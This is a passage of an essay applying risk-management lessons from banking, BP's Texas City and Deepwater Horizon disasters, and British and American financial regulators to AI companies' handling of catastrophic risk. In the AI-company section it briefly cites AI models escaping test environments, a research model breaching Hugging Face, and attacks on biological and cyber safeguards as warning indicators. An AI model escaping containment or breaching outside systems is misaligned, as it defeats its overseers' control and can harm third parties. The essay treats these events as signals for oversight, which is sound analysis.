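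An AI company gains nothing by netting copyright risk against catastrophic risk, because losing a copyright suit does not reduce the losses from an engineered pandemic.

Enterprise risk management also helps managers notice risks that no department was watching. Hoyt and Liebenberg describe how the insurer ACE hired a vice president for enterprise risk, who drew attention to $15 billion that other insurers owed the company. ACE then reduced the amount and chose safer partners. An officer who oversees risk across an AI company might similarly ask who had checked a licensed virology archive for dangerous material.

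### Does it matter how strong the risk officer is?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built a yearly index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer for the whole company
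- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They compared the index with each bank's tail risk, defined as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days, about 13 days a year. The average fall was 4.7 percent. Banks with a stronger index one year had lower tail risk the next. An index that was higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation) went with an average fall of 4.1 to 4.4 percent instead of 4.7.

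Banks that scored high on the index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. In ordinary years, the index was unrelated to share returns. If AI investors behave the same way, a company that strengthens its safety staff probably won't see a higher share price for it until something goes wrong.

It is hard to tell whether strong risk officers made banks safer or cautious banks hired strong risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for the second explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and did not improve it more than other banks. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time and ran further tests, and concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not fully explain the link between strong risk management and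 safety. That seems reasonable, though their index of risk management cannot detect a department like the one at Credit Suisse, which was independent on paper but gave way to the business.

The index also does not show how much a risk officer should cover, including whether the officer should handle copyright. A high score requires an officer who is responsible for risks across the whole bank, which supporters of combined management would like, and who has enough rank to resist the bank's business side, which supporters of separate management would like.

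### Whom should the risk officer report to?

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected data on 372 American banks and could determine reporting lines for 85 of the larger ones. They compared share returns from July 2007 to the end of 2008, when the 85 banks lost 26 percent on average.

After controls, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did 24 to 33 percentage points better than banks with neither this arrangement nor one in which the officer reported to the chief executive. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did 28 to 37 points worse. This looks like a warning for AI companies, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to the chief executive.

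But the result rests on 13 banks, seven whose risk officer reported to the board and six whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could produce much of the difference. If a high reporting line gives an officer more authority, the six banks whose officer reported to the chief executive should also have done better than most. Yet they did worse than the remaining 72, many of which had no officer of that rank.

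A risk committee helped only if it met often. The estimates imply that it had to meet six or seven times a year before a bank did better than one without a committee. Banks with more directors from finance did no better, and did worse in some tests. The most likely reason is that these directors encouraged profitable risks before the crisis, which suggests that expertise on a board offers little protection if its members want growth.

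Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may cost a bank some profit in normal times. The equivalent for an AI company would be a delayed release.

### Whose losses do the studies count?

All these researchers measured harm to the company or its shareholders, and none counted injuries, customers' losses or the cost to taxpayers. A share price cannot fall below zero, so share returns would look the same for a bank that ruined its shareholders as for one that also needed a 50-billion-dollar rescue.

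Insurers' interests overlap with their customers' more than is usual for companies. McShane and colleagues point out that policyholders are also an insurer's main creditors, so an insurer that looks safe can charge more. People who die in an engineered pandemic may never have been customers of the AI company whose model helped cause it, and could not have paid extra for a safer model.

Some evidence suggests that companies take more risk when outsiders would bear part of the loss. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the very largest banks had higher tail risk than their other characteristics would predict. They thought this was consistent with such banks expecting the government to rescue them, though large banks also differ from small ones in other ways.

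Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, is probably the harshest critic of ERM. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he argued that ERM had followed "the logic of the audit trail", in which work counts only if it leaves a record. He also thought that ERM kept organizations focused on what was within their own boundaries when they needed to confront how they depended on one another. In his view, ERM offered protection only under certain conditions at best, and at worst that protection was an illusion.

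Both criticisms apply to an AI company's risk register. A training-data summary is easier to document than a biologist's unease about a model. The register also covers only one company, while a catastrophe might involve a stolen model, a criminal group and a laboratory that unknowingly sold the group materials. Power suggested that business continuity management, which prepares an organization to keep working through a disruption, might offer clues for rebuilding risk management.

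His essay makes an argument and does not test it statistically. The banking studies are some evidence against its most pessimistic conclusion, since banks with strong risk functions did better in the crisis. The audit-trail problem also doesn't favor managing catastrophic risk separately, because a company can fill a separate safety framework with records just as easily.

### How a register can put a catastrophe last

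When a company assesses risk, it matters whose losses it counts. Suppose an AI company is worth 500 billion dollars. It can lose no more than that, even if the damage to everyone else is far larger.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Full cost | Expected cost to society | Most the company can lose | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright loss | 20% | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
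| Consumer penalty | 30% | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Catastrophe | 0.05% | $2 trillion | $1 billion | $500 billion | $0.25 billion |

The catastrophe ranks last in the company's register, although it ranks first for society. The table even overstates the social cost of the other two risks, because a copyright settlement mostly transfers money between parties, while a catastrophe destroys lives and property.

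The ranking affects what the company will pay for. Suppose a safeguard costs 300 million dollars a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe. It saves society an expected 500 million a year but saves the company only 125 million, so a manager who considered only the company's losses would reject it. The same manager would spend 100 million on license checks that halved the copyright risk, because they would save the company 200 million.

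At these odds, the catastrophe would top the company's own list only if the company were worth more than 800 billion dollars. For a company worth 50 billion, the expected loss from the catastrophe would be only 25 million, so a smaller developer has less financial reason to be careful. Anthropic's copyright settlement was far larger than the penalties under SB 53, which pushes real companies toward the same ranking.

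Executives also have personal reasons to prevent a catastrophe. They and their families would be affected by it, and some founded their companies out of concern about it. But a risk register influences which risks a busy board discusses, and the people who fill it in may be several levels below anyone with such motives.

#### The same risks on a five-by-five grid

Many companies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose this one uses the following bands:

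| Score | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $10 million |
| 2 | 1% to under 5% | $10 million to under $100 million |
| 3 | 5% to under 15% | $100 million to under $1 billion |
| 4 | 15% to under 25% | $1 billion to under $10 billion |
| 5 | 25% or more | $10 billion or more |

Add a fourth risk, a late training-data summary with a 20 percent chance of a 50-million-dollar fine. The ranking is now:

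| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer penalty | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Copyright loss | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Late training summary | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The late summary ranks higher than the catastrophe, even though its expected cost of 10 million dollars is a hundredth of the catastrophe's expected cost to society. Counting harm to outsiders would have corrected a ranking by expected cost, but it doesn't change this ranking, because harms of 500 billion and 2 trillion dollars both score 5. No risk in the lowest likelihood band can score more than 5. Redrawing the bands wouldn't fix the problem as long as the top impact band has no upper limit.

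### A separate tolerance inside one register

A company can fix the ranking without keeping a second register. It can set a risk tolerance for the catastrophe and add a rule that any risk above its tolerance goes to the top, whatever its score. The other risks keep their ordinary ranking.

Suppose the company tolerates at most a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe a year. The chance is 0.05 percent, five times the limit, so the company must cut it by at least 80 percent before releasing the model. A safeguard that cuts it by 75 percent would not be enough. The board still receives one report, and the staff can still share the inventory of training data.

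In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) would eventually express such a limit as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, a company can describe a harmful scenario and limit its yearly probability, as in the example above.

Nobody can observe a 0.01 percent chance directly, so the company needs measurable substitutes. Campos and colleagues pair key risk indicators, which are signs of danger such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, with key control indicators, which show how well the safeguards work. If the score passes a threshold, the safeguards must meet a matching target. If they cannot, the company stops development until they can.

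The company could choose the tasks by surveying experts over several rounds. It might ask which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. The answer connects a test score to a real event, which an ordinary benchmark does not do.

### What could defeat the tolerance

*A futility, perversity and jeopardy critique of "risk appetite"* (2018) examines whether setting a risk appetite, the amount of risk an organization is willing to take, can change nothing, backfire or endanger something valuable. A tolerance for catastrophic risk, a related idea, could fail in each of these ways.

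It might change nothing because the estimates are so uncertain. One group of experts might put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.2 percent, which is 20 times the limit, and another at 0.005 percent, which is half of it, so whoever picks the experts may decide the outcome. Measurable indicators help, but someone still has to judge how a test score relates to a catastrophe. This is probably the most serious weakness, and the best protection is for people outside the company to choose the experts or review their work.

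The company might also set the limit too loosely, because a company that would bear at most a quarter of the total damage has reason to accept more risk than society would. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the limit through a democratic process, as they do in other dangerous industries, and that until then AI companies should consult the public and justify any departure from other industries' norms.

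Splitting the catastrophe into smaller risks would also make the limit ineffective. Ten scenarios in the register, each with a 0.009 percent chance, would all pass, but their total would be about 0.09 percent, nine times the limit. Campos and colleagues avoid this by defining the tolerance as the total risk from AI that society will accept. That total has to cover every company, because five companies at 0.01 percent each would together create a risk of about 0.05 percent, the same as the single company's risk in the example before it added safeguards. Only a regulator could divide the total among them.

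The limit could increase risk if the company treated it as an allowance. Managers of a model with a 0.002 percent risk might remove expensive safeguards until the risk reached 0.01 percent. The company can prevent this by requiring staff to keep any safeguard whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes.

Finally, a tolerance could make reporting less honest. An analyst who knows that an estimate of 0.02 percent will stop a launch may feel pressure to write 0.009 percent. A softer ranking creates less of this pressure because less depends on each number. Analysts therefore need a manager who does not benefit from the launch, and the banking studies tried to measure this kind of independence.

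Even a limit that works only puts catastrophic risk at the top of the list. Other duties can still crowd out the work on it, so the company also needs to reserve staff and money for that work.

### Joining safety frameworks with ISO 31000

AI companies' safety frameworks and the international standard ISO 31000 developed separately, and each has something the other lacks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, its AI version and several safety standards, including one for medical devices.

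| | Safety frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Specific dangers, capability thresholds, triggers for testing, and in some cases incident reporting and outside tests | Shared terms, a complete process, and decades of use in dangerous industries |
| Weaknesses | Often no definition of risk, little explanation of thresholds, and no clear link from test results to likelihood and severity | Abstract, not written with frontier AI in mind, and slow to change |

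ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is a long time in AI. The frameworks change much faster, but a company can also weaken them faster.

Ziosi, Gealy and their coauthors would use the standards' process to organize the frameworks' content. Before testing, a company would define the risk, explain why it chose each threshold, and list its options, such as going ahead, adding safeguards, stopping development or withholding the model. It would then translate its test results into likelihood and severity, so that a "high" rating for biology and a "high" rating for cyberattack meant comparable levels of risk. Finally, it would record its decision and assess the remaining risk.

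This would make a common register much more useful. At present, a board that sees a copyright risk in dollars and a biology risk as a capability level has no sound way to compare them. If it had the likelihood and severity of both, the board could see how large the catastrophic risk was and whether it exceeded the board's tolerance. According to the memo, the standards also require companies to provide enough resources for risk management, a requirement that most of the frameworks leave vague or omit. A company that adopted it would have a reason to protect its biosecurity staff's time.

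*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi and colleagues) keeps the sequence of steps in ISO 31000 but gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, because ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of an organization's objectives and Guide 51 starts with harm to people. The paper leaves out two responses that ISO 31000 allows, transferring a risk to someone else and accepting it, because neither reduces the harm.

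Insurance shows why the choice matters. If the company in the example could insure itself against the whole 500-billion-dollar loss, its expected loss from the catastrophe would fall from 250 million dollars to zero, though it would pay a premium. The expected cost to society would still be a billion dollars. Under ISO 31000 alone, the company could record the risk as treated.

Both publications discuss combining two methods for managing the risks of frontier AI. Neither tests whether combining them prevents accidents, and the 2026 paper deliberately proposes no solutions. A company could use the combined method in a separate safety office or a shared one, provided that the risk register counts harm to outsiders and the tolerance for catastrophe is kept out of the ordinary ranking of risks.

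## The BP Texas City explosion and the two kinds of safety

A risk register can rank a catastrophe last, and a company's safety statistics can improve while a catastrophe becomes more likely. The latter happened at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, before an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180.

### How the explosion happened

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the accident began when operators restarted a 170-foot tower after maintenance. For more than three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into it without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm never went off.

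The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened three relief valves. They discharged for six minutes into a drum with a tall stack that was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud of vapor, which probably caught fire when an idling diesel truck backfired. All the dead were contractors working in and around office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

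BP had started the unit although staff had reported that the tower's level indicator was faulty. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. In 2002 engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which burns escaping gas safely, but BP chose a cheaper option.

### Personal safety and process safety

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, strained muscles, vehicle accidents and other accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns the leaks, fires, explosions and toxic releases that can kill many people at once, including people who live nearby. A worker can wear a harness to guard against a fall, but preventing an explosion depends on design, maintenance, alarms and training that no single worker controls.

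American law requires companies to record injuries, so every refinery had an injury rate, the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year. Process safety had no comparable, generally accepted figure.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had judged process safety by personal injury rates, and that falling rates had given it false confidence about its five American refineries. BP had set up the panel at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, and it is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

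In 2004 three major accidents at Texas City killed three workers. That July, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. An executive responsible for health and safety in refining later said that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

The injury rate also affected pay. In the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, cost made up 50 percent of the total and safety 10 percent, and the only safety measure was the injury rate. BP counted a death the same as an injury when it calculated that rate.

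On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later the refinery's top manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

#### Other figures were getting worse

Leaks and other escapes of material at Texas City rose 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95 to 79 percent. The refinery's process safety manager said the share had fallen since 2003, when it stopped counting toward bonuses. The decline is some of the best evidence in the case that staff prioritize the work a company rewards, although budget cuts in those years may also have slowed the work.

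BP had separate process safety figures before the explosion, but it made little use of them. In 2003 its head-office safety staff told a committee of the board that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections. Their report the following year contained neither figure.

### Why one number follows the small accidents

Suppose a refinery has 30 injuries a year and a 1 percent yearly chance of an explosion as bad as 1,000 injuries. Its expected harm is 30 plus 10, or 40 injuries a year. Managers then run a campaign on ladders and seat belts that cuts injuries to 24, while neglected maintenance raises the chance of an explosion to 3 percent. Expected harm is now 24 plus 30, or 54, about a third higher. But in the 97 years out of 100 without an explosion, the company reports that harm has fallen by a fifth.

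Giving explosions more weight in the formula would not help, because the number of explosions is zero in almost every year. Small accidents happen often enough to give a steady number that responds to managers' efforts, so a combined measure rises and falls with them. Texas City's process safety manager made a similar point to colleagues in an August 2004 presentation, which described major accidents as easy to ignore because they were infrequent.

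In 2004, BP staff reported 48,000 safety observations under a program to improve workers' behavior, but the program did not typically examine process safety. Consultants who surveyed the refinery just before the explosion heard from workers that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe.

The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had the same problem. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. From 1995 to March 2005 it made nine planned comprehensive process safety inspections in the industries it had targeted, none of them at a refinery.

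### What the investigators asked BP to change

The solution is to count events that happen fairly often and tend to come before a catastrophe. A refinery with 607 leaks in a year has enough of them to show a trend. Such lagging indicators record failures that have already happened. The Baker Panel wanted BP to combine them with leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, which show that a protection may be weakening. It asked for a first set within six months because it thought a long search for perfect measures would do more harm than good.

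It also made recommendations about people and authority:

- **Expertise:** BP should define how much process safety knowledge each job requires, from executives to contractors, and train people accordingly.
- **Leadership:** A full-time process safety leader, senior enough to influence major spending decisions, should serve the American refineries. The leader would report both to a refining manager and to BP's central safety function.
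- **Pay:** A significant part of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay should depend on process safety results.
- **Board:** The directors should monitor process safety, hire an independent monitor for at least five years, and publish the results at least as prominently as injury figures.

The Chemical Safety Board also recommended that BP appoint an outside director with experience of refineries and process safety. BP had already taken some steps in line with the panel's advice and promised further plans, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* (2007).

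#### What this says about separate streams

The panel wanted process safety to stay connected to the rest of the company. Refinery managers would keep the main responsibility for it, and the specialists would report jointly to them and to the central function. The panel also thought that most personal and process safety accidents came from weaknesses in a site's management systems, which supports the argument that different risks share causes. But it found that good results on personal safety did not guarantee good results on process safety.

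It also warned that BP's head office had ordered so many initiatives, most of them well meant, that they overloaded refinery staff and may have undermined process safety. An AI company with several compliance programs could overload its engineers in the same way if each program sent them its own forms and deadlines.

The refinery's history gives one reason for caution about combining staff. Amoco, which owned the site until it merged with BP in 1999, had a central process safety group under a senior vice president. BP broke up the group and dispersed its work. From 2001 to 2004, the process safety, general safety and environmental departments at Texas City formed a single department serving several plants, and the process safety staff no longer reported directly to the head of the refinery. Process safety got worse in these years, but the refinery was also changing managers often and cutting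 costs, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to the merged department.

Cost-cutting is the main rival explanation for the disaster. Capital spending at the refinery fell 84 percent from 1992 to 2000, and a 2002 study warned BP's executives of a possible major accident. In late 2004 BP's refining leaders asked for another 25 percent cut, and the refinery's head won back less than half of it. Better indicators would have made these cuts harder to defend, but executives who had read plain warnings might have made them anyway.

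BP had expertise at the site too. In 2004, the refinery's process safety manager and two other BP engineers published an article on the lessons of earlier accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. They explained that days lost to injury were a poor guide to process safety. As at Credit Suisse and Wells Fargo, someone understood the problem but could not make the company act on it.

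### The equivalent at an AI company

The closest counterpart to personal safety at an AI company is probably content safety, the everyday work of stopping abuse, harassment and sexual material. A board could easily take a good "safety" figure from this work as evidence of protection against biological weapons, though it is unlikely to read a good copyright record that way.

For example, suppose a company's filters handle 10 million harmful requests a month, and 100 of them seek serious help with a biological weapon. At first the filters block 95 of those 100 and 98 percent of the rest. After an update, they block only 50 of the 100 but 98.5 percent of the rest. The overall rate rises from 98.0 to 98.5 percent, so the monthly report shows an improvement even though the most important filter now misses half of the requests it is meant to block.

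| | Refinery | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, smaller harms | Injuries per 100 workers | Blocked content, closed complaints, answered copyright notices |
| Warning signs of a catastrophe | Leaks of flammable material | Models getting out of test environments, successful attacks on biological or cyber safeguards |
| Protections falling behind | Overdue inspections and alarm tests | Overdue capability tests, unrepaired safeguards, exceptions that managers granted to meet a launch date |

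An escape from a test environment is close to what refineries call a loss of containment. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges at least 80 escapes, so these events may be common enough at that company to give a useful trend. If companies published the number of escapes every quarter, outsiders could see whether containment was improving, which they cannot learn from a list of policies.

Separate numbers can also mislead. BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State reported almost no overdue inspections, but the Baker Panel's consultants found several overdue vessels and numerous overdue pipes. Elsewhere, some refineries counted whole piping systems and others counted single measuring points, so nobody could compare their figures. AI companies' figures would be just as hard to compare if one company counted every blocked escape attempt and another counted only successful escapes.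 A low count might also mean that staff were afraid to report, as many were at Texas City.

### Did separate indicators prevent accidents?

The Chemical Safety Board had also asked the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union to create a national standard for process safety indicators, and the institute published one in 2010. By the explosion's twentieth anniversary, industry, regulators and others had satisfied 25 of the board's 26 recommendations, according to the board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The board also believes chemical plants have become significantly safer, as Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports.

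Neither statement shows that the indicators worked. A closed recommendation means somebody did what the board asked, whether or not fewer people died as a result. The board is also assessing the effects of its own advice. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of separate indicators on major accidents.

It would be hard to show from accident counts that separate safety indicators work. The United States had about 144 refineries in the mid-2000s. If each had a 1-in-200 chance of a major accident in a year, the country would expect about seven in a decade, and chance alone would commonly move that figure up or down by two or three. If separate indicators cut the risk by a quarter, the expected number would fall to between five and six, a change nobody could distinguish from luck. AI catastrophes should be much rarer than refinery accidents, so the same test would be hopeless for AI. The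 case for separate indicators therefore depends mostly on the reasoning behind them and on intermediate evidence, such as the fall in completed tasks after BP changed its bonus formula.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a little over three years after the Baker Panel reported, oil and gas burst from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for almost three months. Transocean, a contractor, owned the rig. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That evening, the crew and BP's supervisors misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed.

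BP had again praised a good injury record just before a disaster, which suggests that parts of the company had not learned the lesson of Texas City. But the blowout is weak evidence that the panel's reforms failed, because the reforms covered only the five American refineries, and drilling belonged to a different part of BP.

The blowout is stronger evidence against relying on indicators alone. By 2006 a committee of BP's board was reviewing six company-wide indicators of major-accident risk, including overdue inspections and uncontrolled releases. The exploration and production business, which drilled the well, was also ahead of refining in its use of leading indicators in 2003. Such indicators can show a board that maintenance is slipping across many sites, but they would probably not have revealed that people on one rig were about to misjudge one test. Preventing that required someone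 on the rig with the knowledge to recognize the mistake and the authority to stop the work.

BP's reforms also applied to the part of the company where the last disaster happened. An AI company could similarly build strong controls around the models it sells and weaker ones around research models like the one that breached Hugging Face.

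## One regulator or two for bank safety and consumer protection

Regulators can also neglect rare disasters, as America's workplace safety agency did with refinery explosions. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the leaders of Britain's financial regulator spent far more time on how firms treated customers than on whether banks could survive.

That regulator was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which operated from 2001 to 2013. It had two main duties in supervising banks. Prudential supervision meant checking that a bank had enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to pay its debts. Conduct supervision meant checking that it treated customers fairly. One team, and sometimes one person, did both for each bank.

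### What the FSA was watching when RBS failed

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) collapsed in October 2008, and the British government put 45.5 billion pounds into it. The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) examines the regulator's own part in the collapse. Reviewers counted the items in the regulator's board papers from January 2006 to July 2007 that concerned banks' prudential risks.

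| Source | Items | On banks' prudential risks |
|---|---|---|
| Major topics the board discussed | 61 | 1 |
| Chief executive's reports to the board | 110 | 1 |
| Reports from the head of retail markets, who was responsible for supervising RBS | 229 | 5 |

That is seven items out of 400. Two of the seven concerned the rival bids by Barclays and RBS for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, whose purchase later played a significant role in RBS's failure. On those two, the board heard how the British and Dutch regulators would divide their responsibilities, but not about the dangers of the takeover.

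The FSA's main conduct program, Treating Customers Fairly, required firms to document fair treatment at every stage of a product's life. Supervisors had to read the documents and visit the firms. The reviewers concluded that this took up a lot of time for the team supervising RBS while prudential risks were growing quickly. The program's last deadline was 31 December 2008, twelve weeks after RBS needed emergency money from the Bank of England.

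RBS had shown enough commitment to the program to reassure supervisors somewhat about its culture toward retail customers. But its survival depended on whether it was overconfident and too focused on profit, and its record on fair treatment was a poor guide to either, much as injury rates at Texas City were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

The team was also small, with seven people at the start of 2005 and the equivalent of four and a half in October 2007, when RBS completed the ABN AMRO purchase. RBS had 226,400 employees in more than 50 countries. For part of 2007, one supervisor covered the investment banking of both RBS and Barclays. After that supervisor left in September, the post stayed empty until the end of April 2008, while a colleague covered it on top of other work.

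### Was the double duty to blame?

In its press release, which appears in Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*, the FSA said it had been "too focused on conduct regulation at the time". Its full report gives several other explanations, some of which would also have applied to a purely prudential regulator.

One factor was a belief, common among regulators and investors, that financial innovation had made banking safer. Board members told the reviewers that they knew bank solvency was important but thought the main risks lay elsewhere. Another was politics. Ministers wanted "light touch" regulation, and in 2005 the FSA's chairman reassured Prime Minister Tony Blair that only six people supervised HSBC.

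Basel II, a new set of international capital rules, also took up much of the time of the FSA's specialist prudential staff in 2006 and 2007. They checked banks' risk models in detail, but the reviewers found that this did not significantly strengthen RBS. One prudential task crowded out others, much as frequent testing crowded out better testing at Anthropic, so a separate regulator would have had the same problem.

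The FSA was also judging itself. The government had decided in June 2010 to break it up, so blaming its structure supported a decision already made and was less critical of the people who had run it. The report did receive some outside scrutiny. UK Parliament's *Memorandum on FSA's report into failure of RBS published* (2011) names two specialist advisers, Bill Knight and Sir David Walker, who gave evidence on the report to the Treasury Committee. The counts are also harder to slant than a general verdict, although the minutes did not record everything and some directors remembered informal talks about banking risks.

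Although conduct issues crowded its agenda, the regulator did not protect customers very well either. During the same period, British banks sold payment protection insurance to people who did not need it or could not claim on it, and they later paid about 38 billion pounds in compensation.

### The division of 2013

In 2009 the FSA's board considered a milder reform, with one sub-board for prudential issues and another for conduct. The new government chose to abolish the FSA instead. On 1 April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took over supervising banks, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over regulating conduct. A separate committee at the Bank watches for risks to the whole financial system.

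Adair Turner, the FSA's last chairman, argued that a body with only prudential duties would stay focused on them even when most people thought the risks were low. This is the crowding-out argument applied to regulators, and it applies specifically to quiet years, because after a crash the risk of bank failure is already obvious.

The FSA's staffing figures support part of this argument and weaken another part. By June 2011 the RBS team had 23 people, about five times as many as in October 2007. The crisis had led the FSA to add these staff while it was still a single body. Dividing the 2007 team would have left two or three people to watch the solvency of one of the world's largest banks. It is still hard to know whether the PRA will resist pressure better during a long calm. Since 2023 British law has given both regulators a secondary objective of supporting competitiveness and growth, the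 same goals that ministers stressed when they wanted light-touch regulation.

#### The cost of two regulators

A large British bank now answers to both the PRA and the FCA. The law requires them to coordinate, and it lets the PRA stop an FCA action that could threaten financial stability. The split between safety and consumer protection is also incomplete, because the FCA still supervises the finances of thousands of smaller firms.

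A single failure at a bank can fall under both regulators. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. The two regulators investigated jointly and fined TSB separately in 2022, £29.75 million from the FCA and £18.9 million from the PRA. Cooperation seems to have worked, but TSB still had to answer to both regulators for the same failure. In March 2025 the government chose to merge a smaller regulator, announcing that it would fold the Payment Systems Regulator into the FCA after businesses complained about dealing with too many regulators.

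#### Do divided systems do better?

International comparisons give some support to divided supervision. Masciandaro, Pansini and Quintyn (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, found that countries with more unified supervision held up worse in the financial crisis. But many of the unified supervisors were in Europe, where banks had bought large amounts of risky American debt, so the result may reflect that exposure more than the structure of supervision.

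Australia has had separate prudential and conduct regulators since 1998, and its banks came through the 2008 financial crisis well. But a Royal Commission reported in 2019 that financial firms had mistreated customers on a large scale despite the dedicated conduct regulator, and criticized that regulator for negotiating with offenders instead of taking them to court. The commission still recommended keeping two bodies.

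### The case for an American consumer bureau

American critics had the opposite complaint, that regulators put consumers second. Before 2011, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for consumer financial law, and several of them also supervised banks' soundness.

The Federal Reserve was their best example. In 1994 Congress gave the Fed power to ban unfair practices in mortgage lending, including by lenders it did not supervise. The Fed issued broad rules in July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed.

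Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a new consumer protection agency in 2007. She pointed out that regulators kept dangerous toasters off the market but did little about dangerous mortgages. The argument was also about incentives. A credit card with hidden fees earns money for the bank, which makes the bank safer, so an official responsible for soundness has a reason to leave the card alone. Some agencies also depended on fees from banks that could switch to another supervisor.

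This conflict of goals is weaker in AI. Obeying copyright opt-outs does not make a biological attack more likely. Transparency and safety do sometimes conflict, because publishing details of a model's safeguards could help an attacker, but a company can usually send sensitive details to the regulator and leave them out of the public version.

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, and it opened in July 2011. It had a single director. Its money came from the Federal Reserve, so it did not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. It took over consumer supervision of banks with more than 10 billion dollars in assets and also covered lenders that no federal agency had examined.

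The bureau set up a public complaints database and required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. By its own count, it won about 20 billion dollars in refunds, canceled debts and other relief. In September 2016 it fined Wells Fargo 100 million dollars over the unwanted accounts, the largest of the three penalties announced that day. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the sales pressure almost three years earlier, so even a specialist agency was slow to act. There is also no comparison showing what the old agencies would have achieved with the same new laws and budget.

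Moving most consumer supervision of large banks to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not make bank supervisors reliably better at keeping banks solvent. Silicon Valley Bank had long been under this arrangement when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. Credit Suisse's risk department failed in the same way with Archegos.

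### What has happened to the bureau since 2025

In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and told staff to stop most of their work. The bureau draws its funding from the Federal Reserve, and in July Congress cut the maximum it could draw from 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses to 6.5 percent.

The administration also tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the staff and later proposed cutting about two-thirds, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). A district judge barred mass firings in March 2025, and in June 2026 the appeals court blocked the newer plan from taking effect immediately. In July, a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director, Berry (2026) reported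 in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*.

The president's nominee, Brian Johnson, is a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. A Senate committee backed him by 13 votes to 11 in September. He would decide whether to revive the firings, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). Later that month, a federal judge ruled that the 2025 attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, the third such ruling, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026).

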